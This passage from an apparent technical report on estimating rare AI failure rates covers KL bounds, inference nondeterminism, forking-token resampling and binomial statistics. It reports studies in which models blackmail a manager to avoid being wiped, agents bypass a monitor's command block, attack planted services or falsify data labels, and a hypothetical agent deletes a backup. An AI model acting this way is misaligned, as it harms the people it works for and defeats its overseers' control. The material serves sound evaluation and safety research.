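This rule averages only over texts that fail, which are a small fraction of what the model writes. The KL divergence averages over everything the model writes, so a rare failure has little effect on it.

Reichherzer and colleagues use a standard identity, the chain rule for KL divergence, to separate the change in the failure rate from everything else. Let q be the failure rate before a change and P the rate after it, and take the average over samples from the changed model. Then the KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of three parts:

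- the divergence between the two failure rates, P·ln(P/q) + (1−P)·ln((1−P)/(1−q));
- P times the divergence among failing responses, which measures how far the mix of failures has changed;
- (1−P) times the same divergence among all other responses.

None of the parts can be negative, so the first part is the smallest divergence that can take the failure rate from q to P. For an increase from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, this minimum is 0.00046 − 0.00010, or about 0.00036 nats for the entire response. A model reaches it by making every failing response about 100 times as likely and every other response about 0.01% less likely. Averaging over samples from the original model instead gives only 0.00009 nats, because that model almost never writes a failing response.

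Rounding alone can cause a divergence far larger than 0.00036 nats. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, ran the same weights of Qwen3-8B through different low-level routines that add numbers in different orders. On texts of 768 tokens, the results differed by 0.17 to 0.22 nats per text, about 500 times that divergence. Lu and Ni conclude that two such measurements can't resolve differences below about 0.2 nats unless both use the same routines. A comparison across different routines could therefore easily miss a hundredfold rise in a one-in-a-million failure.

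The same formula gives the worst-case failure rate for any limit on the divergence. If the agent deletes the backup once in 10,000 responses, the rate could rise to about 38 in 10,000 under a limit of 0.01 nats per response, and to about 400 in 10,000 under a limit of 0.2 nats. Rounding errors are very unlikely to reach these worst cases, because nothing directs them at the failing texts. A fine-tune could come much closer, since its training data may push consistently toward one kind of action.

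Large average shifts can also leave the failure rate unchanged. Suppose the agent has two harmless ways to delete old logs, and uses the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. A fine-tune swaps these shares and leaves the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. The KL divergence is about 4.5 nats, all of it in the third part of the sum. This is more than 12,000 times the amount needed for the hundredfold rise above.

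KL divergence can still be useful. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, three trained toward a particular failure and three trained away from it, and varied the strength of each. When they plotted the failure rate against the KL divergence from the original model, the six curves roughly lined up over four orders of magnitude. The fine-tunes targeted the failure being measured, and the outputs were short pieces of code, so much of the divergence came from the failure itself. The researchers caution that in longer outputs, changes unrelated to the failure may distort the relationship.

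### The same weights in different programs

We can see what small, undirected shifts do in practice by changing the program that runs a model. Wu and Xu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the first 500 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and recorded its logits for the first token of each answer. They ran the same weights in nine configurations. Some differed in number format, including 32-bit FP32 and a simulated version with weights rounded to 8 bits. Others differed in the engine (the software that serves the model), the number of prompts processed together, or how the program computed attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens.

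| What changed | Largest logit change, averaged over prompts | Average total variation | Prompts with a new greedy token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention method, in FP32 | 0.00006 | 0.000003 | 0% |
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| Engine, in BF16 | 0.28 | 0.012 | 1.0% |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in BF16 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 1.0% |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.26 | 0.010 | 1.8% |
| BF16 to 8-bit weights | 0.99 | 0.036 | 3.6% |
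| Attention method, in BF16 | 2.08 | 0.072 | 8.0% |

The two attention methods would give the same results in exact arithmetic. But one rounds its intermediate results to the working format halfway through, which hardly matters in FP32 but changes the greedy token on 40 of the 500 prompts in BF16. Processing each prompt alongside 49 others changed the greedy token on five prompts.

The bounds held in all 7,000 comparisons that Wu and Xu made. The average total variation distance was about 7% of the simplest bound, which is half the largest logit change. This bound is loose because it depends on the most extreme change among 152,064 logits, while most of the probability is on a few tokens.

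The changes were concentrated on near-ties, as the margin condition predicts. Of the 500 prompts, half had a margin above 2.31 and 39 had one below 0.25. Compared with FP32, the five FP16 and BF16 configurations that used the more precise attention method changed the greedy token on 8% to 23% of those 39 prompts, and on none of the other 461. With 8-bit weights, the greedy token changed on prompts with margins of up to 1. The less precise attention method in BF16 changed it on 2.7% of the prompts with margins above 1, which is unsurprising given that the largest logit change averaged about 2.

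In that configuration, the probability of an unlikely token can also change by a large factor, even though the average total variation distance is only 0.07. Wu and Xu drew 10,000 tokens from the configuration and looked up each one's probability in FP32. The most extreme token was about a billion times less likely in FP32.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same concentration at much smaller margins. They ran a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in FP16 on 32,640 next-token predictions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The greedy token changed 62 times, always where the margin was below 0.05. Only 4.3% of the predictions had margins that small.

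Even a rate of 62 in 32,640, or 0.19%, can matter in a long answer. If the changes were independent, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one, and everything after the first could be different. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model write out solutions to math problems, batching changed some part of 54% of the solutions. They then trained the model to favor its top choice more strongly, which reduced this to 38% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Near-ties may be especially common in models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the two most likely tokens in such models often have almost the same probability.

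Most of these changes are harmless, since a different token may just begin a different wording of the same answer. Changes are easier to interpret in models that pick from a fixed list of options, because each one is a changed decision. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) had two such models make the same 2,400 decisions under many conditions. Restarting the server or changing the engine, the batch size or a low-level routine altered between 0% and 0.92% of the decisions. Compressing the weights to about 4 bits altered 3.5% to 5.8%. Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one compressed model's score changed by a net six questions, although 436 of its answers had become worse.

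Such changes matter for safety mainly if they turn refusals into compliance. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested three small models with different batch sizes and estimated that safety behavior changed in about 0.16% of cases. An automated scorer had put the rate at 0.51%, compared with 0.14% for ordinary questions, which made refusals look unusually fragile. Kadadekar read 63 of the cases the scorer had marked as changed and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. Many of the rest were refusals in different words.

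Refusals also no longer looked unusually fragile in a larger test of 15 models, where safety labels changed about as often as other labels. Between 0% and 2.4% of each model's answers flipped, with 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Batching therefore changed whether models refused in some cases, but it did not generally make them less safe in these tests.

An evaluator comparing two versions of a model can remove this noise if the engine has a batch-invariant mode, in which the result for a prompt doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed earlier, and 22 changed again in the standard mode but none in the batch-invariant one. Lu and Ni measured a little over half the usual throughput with an engine in batch-invariant mode. This slowdown is acceptable when measuring how a fine-tune changed the probabilities,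 but the evaluator should use the mode customers will get when estimating how often the product will fail.

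## Finding the tokens where a small shift decides the outcome

Most changed tokens affect only the wording. A coding agent that writes "remove the old logs" instead of "delete the old logs" still does the same thing. But at a few points in a text, a different token leads to a different action, and a fine-tune that shifts the probabilities there can greatly change the failure rate. An evaluator who knows where those points are can check them directly instead of averaging over thousands of tokens that don't affect the action.

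### What makes a token matter

Suppose a text can continue with either of two tokens, and the model picks the first with probability p. Runs that continue with the first token fail at rate a, and runs that continue with the second fail at rate b. From this point on, the failure rate is

F = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If a fine-tune changes p by Δp and leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged, F changes by Δp·(a − b). For a given shift in log-odds, Δp is largest when the two tokens are close to equally likely (see the previous section). But a − b is zero if the tokens begin two wordings of the same plan, so shifting probability from "remove" to "delete" doesn't change the failure rate, even when the two are equally likely.

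The opposite case is a rare token with very different consequences. Suppose that in another task the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. It nearly always starts by looking for old logs, and it deletes the backup in 1 of every 100,000 such runs. With probability 0.001, it instead starts by looking for the largest files on the disk, which include the backup, and it deletes the backup in 30% of such runs. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.3 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00031, or 3.1 in 10,000. About 97% of the lost backups come from a path that the agent takes once in a thousand runs.

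A shift of 0.69 in log-odds has very different effects depending on where it falls:

| What becomes more likely | Its probability | Failures per 10,000 runs | Ratio to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the fine-tune) | | 3.10 | 1.00 |
| Looking for the largest files | 0.1% → 0.2% | 6.09 | 1.97 |
| Deleting the backup, after looking for the largest files | 30% → 46% | 4.72 | 1.52 |
| Deleting the backup, after looking for old logs | 0.001% → 0.002% | 3.20 | 1.03 |

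The most important shift changes a probability by only 0.1 percentage points. The fine-tune would have to raise the log-odds of deletion on the common path by about 3.5, multiplying the odds by 32, to double the overall rate through that path alone.

### Resampling from a fixed prefix

To find such a fork, an evaluator can cut off a finished text after some token and have the model write many new continuations from that point. The judge then counts how many fail. Repeating this at every position shows how the failure rate changes along the text. The rate stays flat where the tokens affect only the wording and jumps at a fork.

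Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used this method to test their forking tokens hypothesis, that swapping a single token for another likely one can greatly change the rest of a text. They had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks with greedy decoding. At every position, they tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers.

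At least one such change appeared in 63% of the answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of the answers to general-knowledge exam questions, 27% of the answers to grade-school math problems, and none of the answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle. In one question about an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other forks looked trivial, such as one in a math problem where the most common final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

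The 5% cutoff is reasonable for studying ordinary answers, but it would hide the fork in the backup example, which has a probability of 0.1%. A better way to find a rare fork is to start with a run that failed and resample backwards. Before the agent decides to look for the largest files, 100 continuations will almost certainly include no deletions. Just after that decision, about 30 of them will. The jump is obvious, although the evaluator needs a failed run first, and would have to sample about 3,200 runs on average to get one. (The section "Rare actions in long runs and agent loops" covers the replay of recorded agent incidents.)

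Finding forks between common outcomes is harder, because small samples produce jumps by chance. If the true failure rate is 50% at two neighboring positions and the evaluator samples 30 continuations at each, the measured rates will often differ by 10 percentage points or more. *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of mistakes in math problems, therefore counts a drop in the success rate only if it is statistically significant. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 work, sampled up to 1,000 continuations per token. The curves became smooth except at the forks, so most of the small jumps in earlier data were probably noise.

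Resampling also takes a lot of compute. The number of positions and the length of each continuation both grow with the length of the text, so the number of tokens to generate grows with the square of that length. For a text of 1,000 tokens, 100 continuations from every position come to about 50 million tokens. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues generated 1.77 billion tokens to study 100 multiple-choice questions with two small models.

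There are several ways to reduce this cost:

- Pool the counts from neighboring positions. In *Forking Fast*, this made 30 samples about as accurate as 100 when the researchers resampled every fourth token. It didn't help at the largest forks, where it made the estimates slightly worse.
- Resample at fewer positions. This works on the flat stretches, but a gap of 16 tokens was wide enough to miss the forks.
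- Use a binary search, as the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 did to find what the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls pivotal tokens. A single jump in a 200-token text takes about eight steps to find. The search can miss a token that raises the failure rate if a later one lowers it again, because the two ends of the stretch then look alike.

Token probabilities are available without resampling, but the positions where the model is undecided between tokens are mostly places where the wording is open. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example from a competition math problem, with 128 line breaks at which the solution could fork. At six of the ten breaks with the most uncertain tokens, the model was already certain to reach the right answer. A better signal came from interrupting the model at each break with a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and measuring how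 much its distribution over answers had changed since the previous break. The ten breaks chosen this way captured 3.6 times as much of the movement in the success rate as the ten chosen by token uncertainty.

An evaluator could try the same with the coding agent by interrupting it with "So the command I will run is" and measuring the probability of a deletion. This would take little compute and help the evaluator choose where to resample, but it wouldn't replace resampling, because an agent that has to name a command early may not name the one it would have reached by itself.

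### Where training changes the probabilities

A fine-tune can change the failure rate through a fork only by changing the token probabilities there or what happens afterwards. An evaluator can find where the probabilities changed by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and comparing their next-token distributions at each position.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team looked for these tokens in models trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. Training barely changed the token distribution at more than 83% of positions with one method and more than 98% with another. To test how much the remaining positions mattered, the team had a trained model write answers but sampled the token from the original model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 5% of the tokens, or 29 per answer, reduced accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%,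 roughly the accuracy of the original model. For a second model with stronger training, replacing 10% of the tokens reduced accuracy from 44.8% to below 8.5%.

Most of the replacement tokens were plausible, and many looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced, so an evaluator can't reliably tell by reading which wording changes are harmless. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. The coding agent was fine-tuned this way, so a long list of shifted tokens is expected and isn't by itself a reason for alarm.

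### The first words of a refusal

For refusals, the tokens that decide the outcome are probably the first few. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two models with safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 97% of its answers with "I am unable". The researchers then measured the KL divergence between each model and its base version, which had no safety training, at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, which suggests that safety training had mostly changed how an answer starts.

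The base models could already continue a refusal once it was started for them. On its own, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2%. For Gemma-7B, the same opening reduced the rate from 85% to 1%.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would concentrate on the start of a refusal. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, training pushes up each token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 2% as the first word, the push is 0.98. If a later word has a probability of 99% because the text is already an obvious refusal, the push is only 0.01. They prove a more general result. If the base model gives every later token a probability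 above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities at those positions (how strongly they respond to a small change in the weights) is at most a constant times √(2ε).

The assumption is too strong for real models. Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities in two Llama base models rose sharply after the first few tokens but then leveled off at around one half. At p = 0.5 the push is still about half its maximum, so their argument explains why early tokens change more, but probably not the whole difference. Qi and colleagues suggest that training also has little chance to correct what follows a harmful opening. People rarely write training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening itself. When Qi and colleagues added examples that switch from harmful content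 to a refusal, the effect of safety training extended further into the answer.

A fine-tune may make the first word of a 300-token refusal less likely and leave the rest almost unchanged, so an evaluator should compare the first few positions separately. But the models that Qi and colleagues tested are old, and a model that reasons before it answers may decide whether to refuse somewhere in its reasoning.

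A small set of words also seems to account for much of the refusal behavior. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its safety-trained version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen the most on average. The top ten included "I", "cannot", "provide" and "but". Adding 5 to the logits of all 50 tokens at every step in the base model reduced the share of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. With 50 random tokens, the share was 35%. Blocking the 50 selected tokens had a much smaller effect, raising the share to 41.5%.

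This is good evidence that these words matter, but it doesn't show that a small shift would be enough. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by 148 relative to any token outside the set. With a push that strong at every step, some answers may have been harmless only because they no longer made sense.

### Resampling the reasoning behind blackmail

Models that reason before they act often give reasons for what they do, and an evaluator might take those reasons to be the cause. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario designed by Anthropic researchers. The model plays an AI assistant that reads a company's email and learns that a manager is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair unless the manager cancels the wipe, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary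 goal is survival."

Macar and colleagues collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. They cut each run off before every sentence of its reasoning and sampled 100 continuations from that point. A language model labeled how each continuation ended, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They measured a sentence's effect as the KL divergence between the distributions of outcomes when the sentence was kept and when the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place.

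At first, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. One problem was that the model often brought the removed idea back later, so the idea wasn't really absent from the comparison. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again whenever the idea came back, counted how many rounds it took to remove it, and measured the effect using only continuations in which it never returned.

Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, so by a standard inequality the blackmail rate changed by at most 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Sentences that identified the affair as leverage had a clearly larger effect, as did sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the manager to say the affair would come out.

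The blackmail rate was about the same whether or not the model wrote that it wanted to survive, so a − b in the formula above was close to zero. Macar and colleagues think these statements are mostly rationalizations, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. If they are right, fine-tuning a model to stop talking about survival might look like a safety improvement without changing the blackmail rate.

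The result comes from a single scenario and doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. The emails about the shutdown were still in the prompt after the researchers removed the sentence, and a motive could affect the model's choices without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't treat it as definitive.

### Inserted text and the model's own text

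A quicker way to test a sentence's effect is to insert a ready-made one into the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues tried this with sentences that might stop the blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from a different run of the same model. Most of these insertions had little effect on the blackmail rate. The researchers then sampled new sentences from the model at the same point and kept those that expressed the same kind of thought. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

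This is likely because a sentence the model could have written at that point fits the surrounding argument, while a generic "But I'm not sure" gives the model little to build on. In the blackmail runs, the reasoning continued as if the sentence weren't there after about a quarter of the inserted sentences, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

Models also respond differently to text that isn't their own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models' next-token distributions had three to four times less entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, when the preceding text was their own. Each of the five models they compared had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and absent in those with about 2 billion. The distribution is flatter after inserted text, much as it is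 at a higher temperature, so an insertion could make a rare action look more common than it is.

Prefilling could also lead evaluators to underestimate how often a model carries out its own harmful plans, because the model may drop an inserted plan that it recognizes as not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. The model returned to its usual answer in 49% of cases. When asked whether the text was its own, it identified about 35% of the insertions and never misidentified text it had really written. In a test that asks models to continue a record of harmful actions, it said it hadn't written the earlier messages 88% of the time, although that test had no genuine records for comparison.

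To test the effect of "look for the largest files first", the evaluator should therefore let the agent write the phrase itself. At a probability of 0.001, this takes about 1,000 samples, but each can stop after the first sentence. The evaluator can then sample full continuations only from the few that contain the phrase.

### When there is no single fork

Some decisions build up gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. They picked 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with one more sentence each time. The share of hinted answers usually climbed steadily instead of jumping at one sentence. The hint had shifted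 many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

A fine-tune can act the same way. If it makes the coding agent slightly less cautious in each of 50 sentences, resampling may find no fork, even though the failure rate has doubled. The difference between neighboring positions will be smaller than the sampling noise. The evaluator can still compare the start of the text with the end, or the overall failure rates of the two models, but neither comparison will identify a token to fix.

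Even when a fork is clear, training the agent to avoid the risky branch may not keep it from taking that branch later. Suppose the developer trains the agent never to begin by looking for the largest files. The agent might look for old logs first, find too few, and turn to the largest files two steps later. If half of the runs that used to begin with the largest files return to them in this way, and fail as often as before, the failure rate falls from 3.1 to about 1.6 in 10,000, rather than to the 0.1 the developer would expect from the common path alone. The developer can find out only by measuring the failure rate over whole runs again after the change.

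## Counting failures directly, and what zero failures shows

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the agent many times and count the failures. One deletion shows that the agent can delete the backup, but not how often it does, and a search that finds no deletions doesn't prove that the rate is zero. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same point about ordinary software. To turn a count into a rate, the evaluator also needs the number of runs and an estimate of how far chance could have moved the count.

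### The binomial model

Suppose that each of n rollouts fails with probability p, independently of the others. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n rollouts fail. Before the fine-tune, the backup agent deletes the backup in an average of 10 out of 100,000 rollouts, but any count from 5 to 16 would be unsurprising.

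An evaluator who sees ten deletions has to estimate the underlying rate from that count, usually with a Clopper–Pearson interval, which excludes every rate that would make a count this high or this low very unlikely. For ten deletions in 100,000 rollouts, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.8 in 10,000. When failures are rare, the relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures seen. The standard error of a count of k is about √k, which is 32% of the count for ten failures and 10% for a hundred. At the observed rate, seeing a hundred deletions would take about a million rollouts.

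### The bound after zero failures

The chance of no failures at all is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing zero failures would have been less than 5%. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

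Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. At 95% confidence, this result still allows a failure rate as high as 1 in 935 (1 in 933 by the approximation). The backup agent would have a 76% chance of completing 2,800 rollouts without a deletion before the fine-tune and a 57% chance after it. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 rollouts without a failure.

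### Zeros in recent system cards

AI companies often report a failure rate of zero without saying how many rollouts they ran. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has several examples. One test started just after a second model had blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of rollouts, and Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI planted vulnerable services next to very hard hacking problems to see whether the model would attack those services instead of solving the problems. Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's text gives neither a number of rollouts nor an upper bound for these zeros, though it warns that a zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

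Without the number of rollouts, a reader can't tell whether the bound is 1 in 34 (100 rollouts) or 1 in 3,300 (10,000 rollouts). Even 100 rollouts without a bypass would be good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at accepting a block, since a model with Sol's 5% bypass rate would have only a 0.6% chance of that result. But Sol's most serious bypasses, which exploited gaps in the blocking system's configuration, occurred in only 0.3% of rollouts. Ruling out that rate for Astra would take about 1,000 rollouts without a bypass.

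OpenAI also reports a rate of 0.0% for destructive actions in simulated workplaces, again without giving the number of tasks. Rounding makes this harder to interpret, because a rate of 0.04% would also appear as 0.0%.

Other results in the same document are easier to use, because OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its test with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and reports exact counts from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which gives an interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700. The two ranges are far apart, so the explanation clearly reduced the failure rate.

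Anthropic reports that monitoring of its Mythos 5.1 model found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or overtly malicious actions. To calculate an upper bound on how often these behaviors occur, a reader would need to know how many outputs the monitoring covered and how likely it was to catch such a case.

A result of zero failures also applies only to the situations tested. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. It reports more unsanctioned attack activity from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done worse than Astra in both of OpenAI's tests above. According to OpenAI's published counts, Astra misbehaved this way in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500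 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Test bounds also don't apply to real use if the model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested.

### When a clean result is strong evidence

How much an evaluator learns from seeing zero failures depends on the failure rate they want to rule out. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated this for eight public test sets. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of no failures on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, and a 59.4% chance on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight sets contains. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

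Kaur measures the strength of a result by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one failure rate than under another. Kaur compares a rate p with half that rate, because companies often claim to have halved failures. For n prompts with no failures, the ratio is [(1−p/2)/(1−p)]ⁿ in favor of the lower rate. Kaur's figures for 520 such prompts, converted from bits to odds, are as follows.

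| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. In the last row, both models would almost certainly produce a clean result, so it is very weak evidence. A single failure is more informative there, but it favors the higher rate by at most 2 to 1.

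A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Kaur describes a clean result above that point as outweighing a single failure. This is correct as a comparison of strength, but above about 0.27% both results count against the higher rate, because even one failure is fewer than that rate predicts.

Safety benchmarks can therefore provide evidence about frequent failures, but the common complaint that they prove nothing is about right for very rare ones. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, finding zero failures can't reach even 2 to 1 for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

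For the backup agent, about 23,000 rollouts without a deletion would favor a rate of 1 in 10,000 over 2 in 10,000 by 10 to 1. But an agent with the lower rate has only a 10% chance of completing that many without a deletion. The developer should therefore expect deletions from both versions of the model and plan to compare the counts.

### Telling 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000

The standard formula for the number of rollouts per model is

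n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂−p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, to 80%. If p₁ is 1 in 10,000 and p₂ is 2 in 10,000, n is about 235,000.

The expected counts show why so many rollouts are needed. In 235,000 rollouts each, the original agent deletes the backup about 23.5 times on average and the fine-tuned one about 47 times. The difference of 23.5 has a standard deviation of √(23.5 + 47) ≈ 8.4, so it is 2.8 standard deviations from zero, which is the 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula. At 1,000 tokens per decision, the two models would write about 470 million tokens in total.

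A doubling is much easier to detect when failures are common. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 rollouts per model, and telling 0.5% from 1% takes 4,670, the number that Kaur also reports. Larger changes are easier too. If the fine-tune had raised the deletion rate tenfold, to 10 in 10,000, roughly 11,000 rollouts per model would do. (The section "Estimating failures too rare to count" covers methods that need fewer rollouts, and "Reporting effect sizes" covers the choice between differences and ratios.)

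### Many samples from few prompts

The binomial model assumes that rollouts are independent. The easiest way to collect 235,000 rollouts is to sample the same prompt repeatedly, since each new situation takes work to build, but this breaks the assumption. Repeated samples from one prompt measure the failure rate for that prompt only.

The agent described earlier deletes the backup 1 time in 100 in 1% of situations and never in the others. An evaluator builds 100 situations and samples each one 1,000 times. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is risky, in which case all 100,000 rollouts are free of failures. The formula for zero failures would then give an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000, well below the true average of 1 in 10,000. If every rollout used a new situation, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 22,000.

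Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of samples per prompt, and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how much more alike two samples from the same prompt are than two from different prompts. ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the example ρ is only about 0.01, but with 1,000 samples per prompt the design effect is 10.9, so the 100,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 9,200 independent ones.

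The same problem affects benchmarks with many prompts written from a few templates. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, a benchmark's effective size is only about 29% of its nominal size. Putting the effective size into the binomial formulas is a rough approximation, and Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial. Neither method helps much when there are no failures, because the evaluator can't estimate ρ from the data. It is safer to use as many different prompts as possible from the start.

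The problem is more extreme when attackers adapt to the model's answers. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

Published counts can also mix up rates per prompt with rates per answer. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, which gave an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The interval for that rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, the rate per answer could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%.

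### Judge errors at low rates

Suppose now that the judge, which we have so far assumed makes no mistakes, still catches every deletion but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe rollouts. If the agent deletes the backup once in 10,000 rollouts, the judge flags that rollout and about ten safe ones. Only about 9% of its flags are correct, and an evaluator who counted flags would report a failure rate 11 times too high.

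In principle the evaluator can correct for this. If the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of safe rollouts, the overall share of flagged rollouts is q = s·p + f·(1−p). Solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q at 11 in 10,000, f at 10 in 10,000 and s at 1, the formula gives the correct failure rate, 1 in 10,000. But because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, a small error in f can change the result a lot. An evaluator who mistakenly put f at 9 in 10,000 would calculate a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and wrongly conclude that the rate had doubled. Even 100,000 rollouts known to be safe would contain only about 100 false flags, which leaves a standard error of 1 in 10,000 on f, as large as the failure rate itself.

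False flags also make real changes harder to detect. When the fine-tune doubles the deletion rate, the rate of flags rises only from 11 to 12 in 10,000. Detecting that rise would take about 1.8 million rollouts per model, instead of the 235,000 needed without false flags.

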